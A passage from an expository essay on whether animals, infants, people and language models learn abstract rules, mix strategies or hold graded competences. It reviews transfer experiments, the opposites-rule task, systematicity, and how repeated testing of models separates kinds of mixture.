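| Half the animals always apply the rule and the other half always guess | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 |
| Have no rule, but give the trained response to the half that resemble trained items, and guess on the rest | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 |
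| Use one ability that works less well with unfamiliar items | 0.70 on every item |

So the rule may govern three-quarters of the responses, half of them, or none.

In 1974 Thomas Zentall and David Hogan trained pigeons on a matching task with red and green lights. The bird saw a sample light and then had to peck whichever of two other lights matched it. The birds did reasonably well when the lights changed to yellow and blue. But the review *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* points out that pigeons treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green. A pigeon that had learned only "after red, peck red" could therefore peck yellow after yellow without any idea of sameness.

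Transfer scores can also underestimate what an animal has learned. Pigeons tend to be wary of anything new, and Zentall (2021) argues in *Macphail (1987) Revisited* that novelty itself can disrupt their accuracy. A bird that has learned a concept might be too unsettled by an unfamiliar picture to apply it.

Blaisdell and Cook (2005), in *Two-item same–different concept learning in pigeons*, describe an older experiment in which the same birds showed signs of both rote and conceptual learning. Charles Edwards and colleagues trained pigeons to peck one key when two shapes matched and another when they differed. The birds had seen a plus followed by a circle, but never a circle followed by a plus. When the new order appeared, they pecked the key for "same", which suggests that they had memorised particular pairs. Yet they later learned the task with colours faster than pigeons for which the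 experimenters had swapped the keys. Blaisdell and Cook think a concept contributed to this faster learning, even though memory for particular pairs had controlled the earlier choices.

### From 8 pictures to 1,024

Katz, Wright and their co-workers tried to turn partial transfer into full transfer by giving animals more examples. Each display had two pictures, one above the other, and a white rectangle. The animal had to touch the lower picture if the two matched and the rectangle if they differed. Training began with 8 pictures, which make 64 ordered pairs, 8 of them matching. Once an animal had learned these, the experimenters added pairs of new pictures to its sessions, 10 for every 90 familiar pairs. They used each new picture only once, so the animal could not learn the answer during the test. Then they doubled the training set and continued.

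After training with 8 pictures, rhesus monkeys, capuchin monkeys and pigeons were all at chance on new pairs, although they had taken 3,000 to 4,000 trials to learn the training pairs. Their accuracy on new pairs rose as the training set grew. It matched their accuracy on trained pictures, about 80 to 85 per cent, when the set reached 128 pictures for the monkeys and 256 for the pigeons.

The extra training alone does not explain the improvement. A control group of pigeons kept working with the original 8 pictures for as long as the others, took the same tests, and never transferred. The animals also did no better on new pictures that people rated as similar to the trained ones. This counts against the fourth row of the table if pigeons and monkeys see similarity roughly as people do.

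Larger sets probably help because they make memorising pairs more laborious. The number of possible pairs is the square of the number of pictures, so it grows from 64 for 8 pictures to 16,384 for 128 and 65,536 for 256, while the relation between the pictures stays the same.

The figures 128 and 256, however, don't measure how clever monkeys and pigeons are, because the size of the first training set also affects transfer. In *Concept Learning Carryover Effects From the Initial Training Set in Pigeons*, Nakamura, Wright and colleagues (2009) started new pigeons on 32, 64 or 1,024 pictures. The birds that began with 64 transferred fully at once. Pigeons that began with 32 or 64 did as well on new pictures as monkeys that had reached sets of the same size. Starting with 8 pictures had apparently taught the earlier pigeons to memorise displays, and the habit persisted when it was no longer useful.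 If so, the two strategies competed in the same birds, and the order of training affected how much the birds relied on each.

Clark's nutcrackers, crow relatives that hide thousands of pine seeds and find them months later, began much better. *Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning* (Wright and Kelly, 2017) reports that the birds scored 66 per cent on new pictures after training on 8. They reached full transfer at 128, as the monkeys had. *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (Wright, Magnotti and colleagues, 2016) found that the birds' average transfer rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the set size, so each doubling of the set added about the same amount.

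The researchers had expected nutcrackers to do well because remembering where seeds are hidden involves relations between things. They then tested magpies, which depend much less on hidden food. According to *Corvids Outperform Pigeons and Primates in Learning a Basic Concept* (2017), the magpies matched the nutcrackers, so the advantage probably belongs to the crow family more generally.

Factors other than the number of pictures also affect how a pigeon solves such a task. In 1997, Wright reported a matching experiment with cartoons of an apple, a duck and some grapes. These make 12 possible displays, and each pigeon trained on only 6. A bird that had memorised whole displays should fail on the other 6, which contain the same cartoons in new arrangements. A bird that had learned "if duck, choose duck" should succeed on them, and a bird that had learned to match should succeed even with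 cartoons it had never seen.

The pigeons' strategy depended on how often they had to peck the sample before choosing. Those that pecked once or not at all had memorised whole displays, while those that pecked 20 times transferred fully to new cartoons after training with just three. This is a mixture across conditions, although different birds took part in each. Averaging across all the birds would have made it look as if pigeons have a mediocre concept of matching, when some had a good one and others had none.

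### Whether to insist on full transfer

Katz and colleagues conclude that researchers should credit an animal with an abstract concept only when it does as well with new items as with trained ones. They argue that an animal that has the concept should be able to use it fully under some conditions, and they regard partial transfer as encouraging but inconclusive. They apply this standard to Blaisdell and Cook's study, in which six pigeons learned to choose between a matching pair and a non-matching pair and then transferred to new colours and shapes. They object that the transfer was partial, that some of the "new" colours may not have been very new, and that repeated tests gave the birds a chance to learn.

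Their rule of treating partial transfer as inconclusive is excellent advice on what to do next. Had they stopped at 8 pictures, they would have concluded that monkeys and pigeons lack a concept that both can learn. But it is too strict as a standard of evidence for anyone interested in mixtures. An animal that uses a rule on some items and memory on others should show partial transfer, so setting that result aside makes such an animal impossible to find. Blaisdell and Cook point out that learning particular items and learning the relation trade off against each other, so an animal's transfer score may understate how much of the concept it has.

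Even full transfer does not show that a rule governs every response. An animal that scores 85 per cent on both old and new pictures might be applying a perfect rule on 70 per cent of trials and guessing on the other 30 per cent, since 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Equal scores are still good evidence that memory for particular pictures adds nothing.

Full transfer may not require the animal to compare the two pictures. The pigeons and rhesus monkeys had to touch the upper picture before the lower one appeared, so they could have succeeded by judging whether the lower picture looked like something they had just seen. Maes, De Filippo and colleagues (2015) raise this possibility for the pigeons in *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans*. Such a judgment might need only a simple mechanism. In *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network*, a computer model based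 on the insect brain can learn a limited form of "same" just from its cells responding less to a repeated stimulus, as long as the delay is short. An explanation based on familiarity fits capuchins less well, because they saw both pictures at once and still reached full transfer at 128 pictures.

Partial transfer is much more informative when researchers look at which new items the animal gets right. Hoeschele, Cook and colleagues (2012), in *Auditory Same/Different Concept Learning and Generalization in Black-Capped Chickadees*, trained chickadees to tell sequences of identical notes from sequences of different ones. The birds transferred to new notes within the range of pitches they had trained on, but only to a limited extent outside it. An average over all the new notes would have hidden this difference and looked like one of the many results that support every row of the table.

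### The opposites rule

Partial transfer is hard to interpret, largely because an animal that hasn't learned the rule can still be right half the time by guessing. A task in *Feature-based and rule-based generalization in human associative learning* (Shanks and Darby, 1998) reduces this problem by using new items on which the leaner strategy leads to the wrong answer.

Participants play an allergist who must predict which meals will make a patient ill. Foods A and B each make him ill when eaten separately, but not when eaten together. Foods C and D are harmless separately but make him ill together. Both patterns follow an opposites rule, in which a pair has the opposite effect to its members. Participants can score perfectly in training either by memorising every meal or by noticing the rule.

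Some patterns in training are incomplete, and subjects are tested on the missing parts. These are diagnostic items, meaning that the two strategies predict different responses to them.

| Learned in training | New item | Prediction from similarity | Prediction from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| I and J each cause a reaction | I and J together | Reaction | No reaction |
| M and N are each harmless | M and N together | No reaction | Reaction |
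| K and L together are harmless | K or L alone | No reaction | Reaction |
| O and P together cause a reaction | O or P alone | Reaction | No reaction |

Someone who always uses the rule gives the rule's answer every time, and someone who always goes by similarity never does. Guessing and an even mixture of the two strategies both give the rule's answer 50 per cent of the time, so scores are ambiguous in the middle but not near either end.

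Maes and colleagues adapted the task for 24 thirsty rats, which could earn water by pressing a lever during certain sounds and lights. After 27 days with complete patterns, they gave each rat two new signals, E and F. Pressing during either signal earned water for half the rats and nothing for the other half. Then they presented E and F together for the first time. Rats following the rule should have pressed less if they had earned water during E and F, and more if they had not. No rat met the researchers' criterion for following the rule, which was a change in the predicted direction of at least one standard deviation, a measure of how much the rat's pressing varied on comparable trials.

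Forty-eight people did a similar task with a space bar and gold coins, and 26 met the same criterion, 13 in each group. The group averages still resembled those of the rats, with people pressing more during the new pair if its members had earned coins separately.

This is puzzling, since slightly more than half the people supposedly did the opposite. Late in training, people who could earn coins during E and F pressed about 22 more times than people who could not. If the groups were equal in size, with 13 rule followers out of 24 in each, and everyone responded to the new pair all or nothing, the averages should have differed by about 2 presses in the direction the rule predicts. Instead, they differed by about 11 presses in the other direction.

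Many of the 26 must therefore have pressed at a middling rate, which met the criterion but fell well short of the reversal the rule requires. They may have blended the two strategies or been cautious about an unfamiliar combination. People did differ from rats, but the figure of 26 out of 48 overstates how fully they used the rule.

A second pair of experiments used Chinese characters and a choice between left and right. All six pigeons that reached the test went by similarity, giving the rule's answer on 6 to 38 per cent of new items. Of the 25 people who finished, 16 gave the rule's answer more than half the time. The average for all 25 was about 55 per cent, close to what guessing would produce, but individual scores ranged from 21 to 88 per cent.

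Each person answered 24 new items. Someone who guessed throughout would give the rule's answer on 7 to 17 of them about 98% of the time. By that standard, only four people clearly followed the rule and three clearly followed similarity. The other 18 may have been mixing strategies or guessing.

Maes and colleagues also drew evidence from how fast their subjects learned. The pigeons first learned to go one way for single characters and the other way for pairs, and then had to do the reverse with new characters. All of them scored below 50% correct in their first session on the new problem, as if they had learned something like "more on the screen, go right". Every person mastered the new problem within one block of trials, which fits the idea that people carried over the rule.

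But faster learning is weak evidence for a rule. Baetu, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Fluid Abilities and Rule Learning*, gave students problems with no simple rule, in which AB and CD led to an outcome but AD and CB did not. Students who scored higher on tests of abilities such as abstract reasoning still improved more on a second problem of this kind. They had probably learned to treat each pair as a unit, which would also help with the opposites task.

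The animals' failure is just as open to interpretation. The rats and pigeons had seen only one complete example of each pattern. Pigeons trained on 8 pictures also seemed to have no concept of sameness until their training was expanded to 256. Maes and colleagues accept that more examples, or an easier rule, might produce a different result.

### Who uses the rule

Psychologists of very different views agree that simple associative models do not predict the rule's answers in this task. Anthony Dickinson has nonetheless suggested how one might. Foods A and B each lead people to expect illness, so together they produce an unusually strong expectation, but in training no illness follows. If people learn to associate that strong expectation with no illness, they will also predict no illness for I and J together. The rule's answers may therefore have a lean explanation. The claim that people mix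 strategies in this task does not depend on whether Dickinson is right, because it requires only two procedures that give different answers.

Dickinson's proposal would have to account for a result in *Effects of Concurrent Load on Feature- and Rule-based Generalization* (Wills, Graham and colleagues, 2011). Half the participants had to remember numbers while doing the allergy task. They heard six digits before each meal and afterwards had to say which digit had followed a particular one. The analysis included only participants who had reached at least 89 per cent correct in training, and the groups with and without the memory task were equally accurate by the end of training.

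The researchers compared participants' answers about the new meals using an index that runs from −1, for someone who always goes by similarity, to +1, for someone who always follows the rule. The average was 0.65 without the digits and −0.33 with them. If each answer came from one strategy or the other, applied without error, participants used the rule for about 83 per cent of answers without the digits and 34 per cent with them.

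A second experiment, with 148 students, separated the effect of the digits in training from their effect in the test. Digits during training again shifted the average from rule (0.26) to similarity (−0.22). Digits during the test made no detectable difference. Wills and colleagues suggest that people begin by memorising meals, and that those with attention to spare do the hard work of finding a rule, which is then easy to use and saves them most of the effort.

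Other results complicate that last claim. Pedro Cobos and colleagues found in 2017 that people relied on similarity under strict time limits and on the rule without them. *Working memory load impairs transfer learning in human adults* (2023) reports that a memory load during the test did impair transfer in a different task, where people had to extend learned links to new combinations.

A memory load can also affect either factor in the formula for a mixture, by making people less likely to use a rule or worse at using it. In *The Effect of Concurrent Auditory Working Memory Task in Auditory Category Learning*, people who sorted sounds by a rule were slower and less accurate when they did a memory task at the same time. They were still using a rule, so their lower scores do not show a change of strategy. The allergy task is better suited to detecting such a change, because the scores of a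 rule follower who is only careless should drift towards 50 per cent, while the scores of someone who switches to similarity should fall below it.

Some people seem more inclined to look for rules than others. Wills, Barrasin and McLaren (2011), in *Working Memory Capacity and Generalization in Predictive Learning*, tested the working memory of 42 adults and compared the top and bottom quarters. The top quarter tended to follow the opposites rule, while the bottom quarter judged by similarity. But the bottom quarter had also learned the original meals less well, which may explain part of the difference.

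*Individual differences in learning and transfer* provides better evidence of a lasting tendency. It divided people into those who learned a numerical rule and those who memorised examples, and found that the rule learners were also less influenced by superficial resemblance in a separate sorting task. *Rule abstraction, model-based choice, and cognitive reflection* similarly found that people who use the opposites rule tend to plan ahead in a decision task that separates planning from repeating whatever has just been rewarded.

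One person can also mix the two strategies, so the mixture is not only across individuals. In *Individual Difference Factors in the Learning and Transfer of Patterning Discriminations*, Maes, Vanderoost and colleagues (2017) gave 60 people a version of the task with fruit drinks that made the drinker happy or sad, and each person judged six new drinks twice. Only 8 people followed the rule every time and only 4 went by similarity every time, while the other 48 did some of each.

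Accuracy at the end of training explained 12 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the rule, and the evidence for a link with intelligence was inconclusive. Nobody had separated the ability to find the rule from the willingness to apply it. Someone who followed the rule in 8 of her 12 answers may have switched strategies from trial to trial, or trusted the rule for pairs but not for single fruits. Or she may have used only the rule but grasped it too weakly to apply it every time.

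## What it is for a competence to come in degrees

A person who follows a rule only some of the time may have one limited competence rather than two strategies. Psychologists and philosophers call a competence "graded" in at least four senses. It can be weak, unreliable or narrow, or it can consist of several abilities that have developed unevenly. Evidence that a competence is graded in one of these senses is often not evidence that it is graded in the others.

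### Infants who look but do not reach

The psychologist Jean Piaget found that infants do not retrieve a completely hidden toy until they are about 8 months old. He concluded that younger infants do not understand that things continue to exist when out of sight. Later researchers measured how long infants look at events, and found that infants of three and a half months look longer at impossible ones, such as a screen that seems to swing through a box hidden behind it. These infants apparently expect the box to still be there.

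A common explanation is that young infants know where the toy is but can't yet act on one thing, such as a cloth, to get another. In *Rethinking Infant Knowledge*, Munakata, McClelland and colleagues (1997) tested this by first teaching 7-month-olds to pull a towel that had a toy on its far end. They then put either a transparent or an opaque screen between the infant and the toy. The infant had to pull the towel the same way with both screens. Half the trials had no toy, to measure how often infants pulled the towel for its own sake.

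With the transparent screen, the 12 infants pulled in the towel on an average of 5.1 out of 7 trials when there was a toy and 2.3 when there was not. With the opaque screen, the averages were 3.2 and 2.5. The toy added 2.8 pulls when it was visible and only 0.7 when it was hidden. An inability to use the towel cannot explain this difference. The evidence is fairly thin, however, since ten other infants never learned to pull the towel reliably, and the difference is significant at the usual level only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.03).

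Munakata and colleagues propose that brain cells that respond to a visible toy keep responding, more weakly, once it disappears. Experience strengthens the connections that sustain this activity. Weak activity is enough to create an expectation, so the infant looks longer when something contradicts it, but reaching requires stronger activity. Suppose the looking test requires a strength of 0.3 and reaching behind a screen requires 0.7. An infant whose representation of the hidden toy has a strength of 0.5 will pass the looking test and fail the reaching test, although she has the same representation in both.

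Five-month-old infants also reach for toys in the dark, well before they can retrieve toys from behind screens. On the graded account, a weak representation is enough in the dark because infants see nothing that conflicts with it, whereas with a screen, they see the screen where the toy was. But Shinskey and Munakata (2003) note that the older explanation also fits this result, since infants in the dark can reach straight for the toy.

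Something similar may happen in adults with prosopagnosia, who cannot recognise faces after brain damage. Some of them relearn the correct name for a face faster than they learn a wrong one. Martha Farah and colleagues attribute this to a single damaged system whose representations are too weak for a patient to name the face but strong enough to speed up relearning.

### Small errors over many steps

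Reliability is different from strength. A bookkeeper may know exactly how to add a column of figures and still sometimes make a slip. If she gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and her slips are independent and never cancel out, her chance of a correct total is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Steps | Chance of a correct total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 = 95% |
| 5 | 0.95⁵ = 77% |
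| 12 | 0.95¹² = 54% |

An employee might use the same correct procedure for every sum but occasionally slip in the long columns. Her employer might look at those columns and wrongly decide that she only half understands addition. A language model that makes occasional slips in a long calculation might likewise be using a correct procedure throughout.

The calculation also works in reverse. A score of 77 per cent on five-step sums implies 95 per cent accuracy per step, which predicts 54 per cent on twelve-step sums. If she gets only 20 per cent of those right, independent slips at a constant rate cannot be the whole explanation. She may, for instance, lose her place in long columns.

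### Islands of practical rationality

An ability can also be strong and reliable but work in only a few situations. The philosopher Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, argues that animals can have "islands of practical rationality", areas of life in which they act for reasons that they cannot apply elsewhere. She imagines a monkey that makes transitive inferences about social rank and uses the conclusions sensibly for various purposes. But it may be unable to work out that tree A has more fruit than tree C when A has more than tree B and B has more than C.

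Evolution could have produced such a monkey if the inference was mainly useful in dealing with other monkeys. Hurley offers this only as a possibility, and her argument does not require that any such monkey exists. People may show a milder version of this pattern. Some psychologists have claimed that people are much better at spotting violations of an "if–then" rule when the violation amounts to cheating, even if the logic is identical.

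In *Charting control-space*, a comment on Hurley's *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003), Sterelny agrees that there is a wide range of possibilities between a creature of habit and a full rational agent. But he doubts that everyday notions such as acting for a reason are the right way to describe them.

### Uneven abilities

Strength, reliability and range each suggest a scale from less to more, but some differences in flexibility do not fit on one scale, as Hurley shows with experiments on rats. Rats learn to approach the place where sugar arrives. If sugar then becomes associated with nausea, they immediately approach less, but they keep approaching even when doing so cancels the food. Lever pressing shows the opposite pattern. Rats press less when pressing no longer brings food, but after sugar becomes associated with nausea, they do not press less until they have encountered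 the sugar again. Approach responds better to a change in what the rat wants, and pressing responds better to a change in how to get it, so it makes little sense to ask which is more flexible overall.

The philosopher James Woodward has argued that human understanding of causes is likewise a bundle of separate abilities. A later model builds on his idea by giving each species a position on three dimensions:

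- **Sources** are the ways an animal can learn about causes: from its own actions, from watching others act, or from watching events that nobody brings about.
- **Integration** is how well it can combine different pieces of causal information.
- **Explicitness** is how freely it can put the information to use, for instance by finding a new means to an old goal.

New Caledonian crows are uneven on the first dimension. They learn well from their own actions and can judge an object's weight by watching it move in a breeze, but they show no ability to imitate other crows. The piping plover, a small shorebird, combines a lot of information to decide whether an animal is a predator, but its only response is then to pretend to have a broken wing, so it is higher on integration than on explicitness. Human toddlers are also uneven, since at 24 months they can learn that one event predicts another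 yet fail to produce the first event themselves to get the second.

The model's main weakness is that nobody has worked out how to use an animal's behaviour to place it on these dimensions. Its proponents suggest averaging several abilities within each dimension, but they admit that an animal's score on one ability may not predict its score on another well. Even with good measurements, if a crow were ahead on one dimension and a plover on another, we couldn't say which understands causes better without deciding how much each dimension counts.

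### What "partly abstract" can mean

An abstract strategy depends on the relation in a problem, so a natural way to measure how abstract a competence is would be to change the items, keep the relation, and see how much of the performance survives:

$$\text{share retained} = \frac{\text{score on new items} - \text{chance}}{\text{score on trained items} - \text{chance}}$$

If an animal scores 90 per cent on trained items and 70 per cent on new ones, where chance is 50 per cent, it retains (70 − 50)/(90 − 50), or half, of its advantage over guessing. Partial transfer like this could still come from a mixture. The figure also means little without a description of how the new items differ from the trained ones, because the same animal might keep its full advantage when the colours change and lose all of it when the objects change.

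A task with broken strings shows why the kind of change matters. Two strings or strips of cloth each have food at the far end, but one has a gap in it, so the animal has to pull the intact one. Seed, Hanus and Call (2011), in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*, review how different species cope. Cotton-top tamarins, small monkeys, needed over a hundred trials to learn the task, but then mostly kept succeeding when the colour, shape and texture of the cloth changed. Pigeons that had learned one version failed when its colour and shape changed. Great apes solved the task at once with string or cloth but performed at chance with wooden canes, although they had only six trials.

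Even the tamarins' success does not show that they understood connection. As Seed and colleagues point out, an animal could pass almost all of these tests by avoiding any visible gap between itself and the food. Chimpanzees in Daniel Povinelli's experiments did not avoid a broken tool when its two pieces lay end to end. Transfer shows only that a strategy depends on something all versions of the task share, which may be a visual pattern.

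Seed and colleagues therefore tried the reverse, keeping the visual pattern but removing its physical connection to the food. They covered the middle of the strings with a lid and stuck an intact string and a broken one on top, above the real ones. The apes could still get the food every time by pulling on the side where the string on the lid was intact. Five of six chimpanzees and three of six bonobos solved the ordinary version, but none solved the covered one in 100 trials. If they had only learned that a gap in a white line means no food, they should have done nearly as well with the lid, unless the lid distracted them.

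Seed and colleagues conclude that apes have a structural kind of knowledge, which goes beyond appearances but falls short of using symbols. It is reasonable to call this knowledge "partly abstract", provided that the phrase is short for a list of which changes the ape can cope with and which it cannot.

### Gradual averages and abrupt pass marks

Whether a competence seems to appear gradually or suddenly is not a safe guide to whether it comes in degrees. Suppose each of five birds scores 50 per cent until it discovers a rule and 100 per cent from then on. If the first bird discovers it on day 2, the second on day 3, and so on, their average score rises by 10 points a day, although each bird's own score jumps. A sixth bird improves by 10 points a day, but its trainer records only whether it has reached a pass mark of 85 per cent, so its record changes suddenly from fail to pass.

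| Day | Average of the five birds | Score of the sixth bird | Trainer's record of the sixth bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | Fail |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | Fail |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | Fail |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | Fail |
| 5 | 90% | 90% | Pass |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | Pass |

The five abrupt learners produce the smooth curve, and the gradual learner produces the sudden change from fail to pass.

Charles Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam argued in 2004 that the smooth learning curves in textbooks are often averages of this kind. In a variety of conditioning experiments, they found that individual animals changed more abruptly than models of gradual learning predict. *Slow or sudden*, a review for neuroscientists, also notes that group averages hide how quickly many animals go from novice to expert. The problem is especially serious for rules. According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*,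 people may discover a rule suddenly but at different times, so a group's curve mixes those who have the rule with those who do not.

But some individuals learn gradually. Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, gave rats 360 trials in which a sound or light came before a food pellet, and counted how often each rat checked the food tray. He fitted each rat's record with a curve that could be gradual or close to a single step. One typical rat took 75 trials to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final rate. The records were noisy, and on average the curves explained only about 30 per cent of the variation between trials.

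Gradual learning can look like sudden insight if a rat responds only once its learning passes a threshold. Some of Harris's rats did not respond for many trials before they started, and a gradual model with such a threshold fitted just as well. With the link strengths in the earlier Rescorla–Wagner table, a rat with a threshold of 5 would not respond on the first four trials and would start on the fifth, although it had learned most on the first.

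Scoring only final answers also makes gradual gains in reliability look sudden. If someone's accuracy per step rises from 80 to 90 to 99 per cent, her accuracy on twelve-step problems rises from 7 to 28 to 89 per cent. She may seem to have acquired a new ability when she has only become more careful.

### Graded or mixed

In a mixture, different strategies govern different responses, whereas a graded competence is a single competence that sometimes falls short. The two differ in what happens when the competence falls short. Suppose two bookkeepers both get 54 per cent of their twelve-step totals right. One adds every column and makes slips. The other adds the short columns but copies last month's total when a column is long. The second bookkeeper will be right about a long column whenever its figures have not changed since last month, but whether they have changed makes no difference to how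 often the first is right.

A competence can be graded and also form part of a mixture. When Hurley's monkey has to choose between trees, it may guess, in which case it has only a narrow competence. If it instead goes to the tree that fed it yesterday, it has a narrow competence and a second strategy for everything outside that competence, which is a mixture across items.

Another of Piaget's discoveries shows that it can be hard to tell which description fits. Infants who have found a toy at one place, A, often reach there again after watching someone hide it at B. Occasionally they look at B while reaching for A. Perhaps they know the toy is at B, and so look there, but cannot suppress the habit of reaching for A. Munakata and colleagues prefer to attribute the mismatch to one weak representation of the toy at B, which is enough to guide the eyes but not the hand.

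Infants wrongly search at A even if they have only watched the toy appear there and have never reached for it, which is hard to explain by habit. But a weak memory of B explains only why infants miss B, not why they choose A. Something from the earlier trials must still draw them there, so even the graded account needs a second influence on the infant's choice.

### Whether a rule can be half grasped

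Some philosophers would say that an abstract competence cannot come in degrees, because one either grasps a rule or does not. The most influential basis for this view is an argument in Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observe that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They call this feature of thought systematicity, and explain it by saying that thoughts, like sentences, have parts and a structure. Someone who has the parts and the structure can put the parts in either order. A system that stored each thought as an unstructured whole could have one of these thoughts without the other.

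If they are right, a creature that represents "X is the same as Y" should be able to put anything it can recognise in place of X and Y. The pigeons that pecked "same" when a familiar plus and circle appeared in a new order would have had no concept of difference, rather than half of one, and partial transfer would be a sign that they had memorised cases.

The standard reply distinguishes competence, what someone knows, from performance, what she does with it on a given occasion. Tiredness, distraction and limited memory affect performance. On this view, the bookkeeper who gets 54 per cent of her totals right has a complete grasp of addition, so unreliability is no problem for Fodor and Pylyshyn. Hurley similarly says that people who reason better about cheating than about other violations of a rule have general abilities that they do not always exercise, and that what they can say provides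 separate evidence of those abilities.

This reply can excuse any failure unless someone shows that the supposed obstacle was responsible. One test is to remove the obstacle, or make it equal across conditions, and see whether the failures disappear. Munakata and colleagues made visible and hidden toys equally hard to fetch. The infants still did worse with hidden toys, so difficulty with the action was not the whole problem. A defender of all-or-nothing knowledge could appeal to memory or attention instead, but would need to test that explanation too.

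The same issue arises in tests of AI models. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites Chaz Firestone's warning that differences in how researchers give a task to people and machines can hide what either can do. In *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025) tried removing one possible obstacle, the form in which a problem reaches the model. They used LLaMA2-7b, a small language model from 2023 that scored close to chance on multiple-choice puzzles about patterns and causes. They retrained only its input layer, which turns pieces of text into the numbers the model works with, and its performance on some of the puzzles became nearly perfect.

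Yun and colleagues compare the untrained model to database software that cannot read another program's files. Such software is still abstract, because it works on any data in the right format. But they acknowledge that retraining the input layer could also have taught the model part of the task. Retraining on one puzzle helped with related ones almost as much when the training answers were randomly shuffled. Most of what carried over was therefore familiarity with the materials, not the logic of the puzzles.

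Narrow competence raises a different difficulty for the all-or-nothing view, and the competence–performance distinction does not resolve it. Hurley asks whether someone who makes transitive inferences only about social matters follows the rule of transitivity badly, or perfectly follows another rule, "stransitivity", which applies only to social matters. If the second kind of description is always available, everyone fully grasps some rule. The all-or-nothing view is then safe but uninteresting, because every difference of degree becomes a difference in which rule someone has grasped. Hurley thinks that facts outside the animal, such as what its abilities evolved to do, can settle which rule it is following, though she admits that her case is not conclusive.

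Munakata and colleagues would reject the idea that subjects must be consulting a rule. Planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws without consulting them. Similarly, as the connections in an infant's brain grow stronger, her behaviour could fit, in more and more situations, the principle that hidden objects continue to exist. This is a good explanation of how something that looks like a rule could develop by degrees. But Fodor and Pylyshyn could still fairly ask why adult thought should end up as systematic as it does.

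### What a graded claim must specify

The other common complaint is that "to a degree" is too vague to be proved wrong. Any score between chance and perfection is compatible with partial competence, so someone who says only that a crow plans "to some extent" has predicted almost nothing. The complaint is justified unless they also specify what varies, how to measure it, and how it affects performance on tasks other than the one that prompted the claim.

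| What comes in degrees | What the claim must specify | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Which tasks need a stronger representation | Many infants retrieve hidden toys but do not look longer at impossible events |
| Reliability | The chance of an error at each step | 77% correct with five steps but 20% with twelve |
| Range | The situations in which the ability works | The monkey makes the inference about fruit trees as easily as about rank |
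| Position on several dimensions | A scale for each dimension | Tests of the same dimension put the same species in quite different orders |

The measurement must be independent of the result it is supposed to explain. It would be circular to say that reaching needs a stronger representation than looking if the only evidence were that infants succeed at looking tasks before reaching tasks. Munakata and colleagues offer other reasons, such as the greater effort and complexity of reaching, and they predicted the difference between the two screens before running the experiment. But they had no direct measure of how strong an infant's representation was, so the numbers 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 are only illustrative.

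An ordering can be enough to make a graded claim testable, even without exact numbers. For example, someone might propose that a species learns about causes by watching only if it can also learn about them from its own actions. One species that learned about causes only by watching would refute that proposal.

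## Finding mixtures by comparing items

Partial transfer is more informative when researchers know which items a subject got right, and repeated tests on the same item add detail. An animal may learn from its first attempt at a new item, but a language model's weights stay fixed during use, so a researcher can ask it the same question in ten separate conversations and count how often it succeeds.

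### What repeated answers add

Suppose a model answers 100 two-choice questions ten times each and is right 70 per cent of the time. It may have a 0.7 chance of success on every question, or it may know the answers to 40 questions and guess on the other 60, since 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 is also 0.7.

The average is 7 correct answers per question either way, but the spread around it differs. The variance, a standard measure of spread, is the average squared distance from the mean. If every question has a 0.7 chance, it is 10 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 2.1. If the model knows some answers and guesses the rest, the guesses vary by luck, with a variance of 2.5, and the two groups of questions also have different averages, 10 and 5:

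$$0.6 \times 2.5 + 0.4 \times (10-7)^2 + 0.6 \times (5-7)^2 = 7.5$$

The difference is easy to see in the individual scores.

| | Same 0.7 chance on every question | 40 known, 60 guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of correct answers per question | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| Questions answered correctly all ten times | about 3 | about 40 |
| Questions answered correctly four times or fewer | about 5 | about 23 |

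A high variance shows only that some questions are harder for the model than others. A single skill that becomes gradually less reliable across the questions could also produce a high variance. If the chance of success is 0.9 on 20 questions, 0.8 on another 20, and so on down to 0.5, the average is still 70 per cent and the variance is 3.9.

A low variance does not rule out a mixture either. If the model picks a strategy afresh on each attempt, using a perfect rule 40 per cent of the time and guessing otherwise, every question has the same 0.7 chance of a correct answer and the variance is 2.1. Counting correct answers per question cannot reveal this kind of mixture, which is across repeated trials.

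The ten answers also have to be independent. At temperature zero, a model tends to give the same answer each time, so it may get a question right all ten times or wrong all ten times. The variance is then 21, whatever strategy the model uses.

The accuracy of real models can vary more than a constant chance of success would predict. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on exact calculations and compared their accuracy across batches. For adding numbers and replacing letters, the variance was 1.0 to 1.9 times what a constant chance predicts. For multiplying Pauli matrices, which physicists use to describe the spin of particles, it was 4.8 to 5.9 times. Errors in the matrix products were therefore clustered, but the variance alone does not explain why.

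### Right once and right every time

Two models can have the same accuracy on a single try but differ in consistency. Suppose both score 97 per cent. One makes occasional slips, with a 97 per cent chance of getting any question right, so its chance of answering a given question correctly four times in a row is 0.97⁴, or 89 per cent. The other has a few fixed gaps. It always gets the same 97 questions in 100 right and the other 3 wrong, so it answers 97 per cent of them correctly four times in a row.

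*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of accuracy on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four. Each family has one original question and three versions with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

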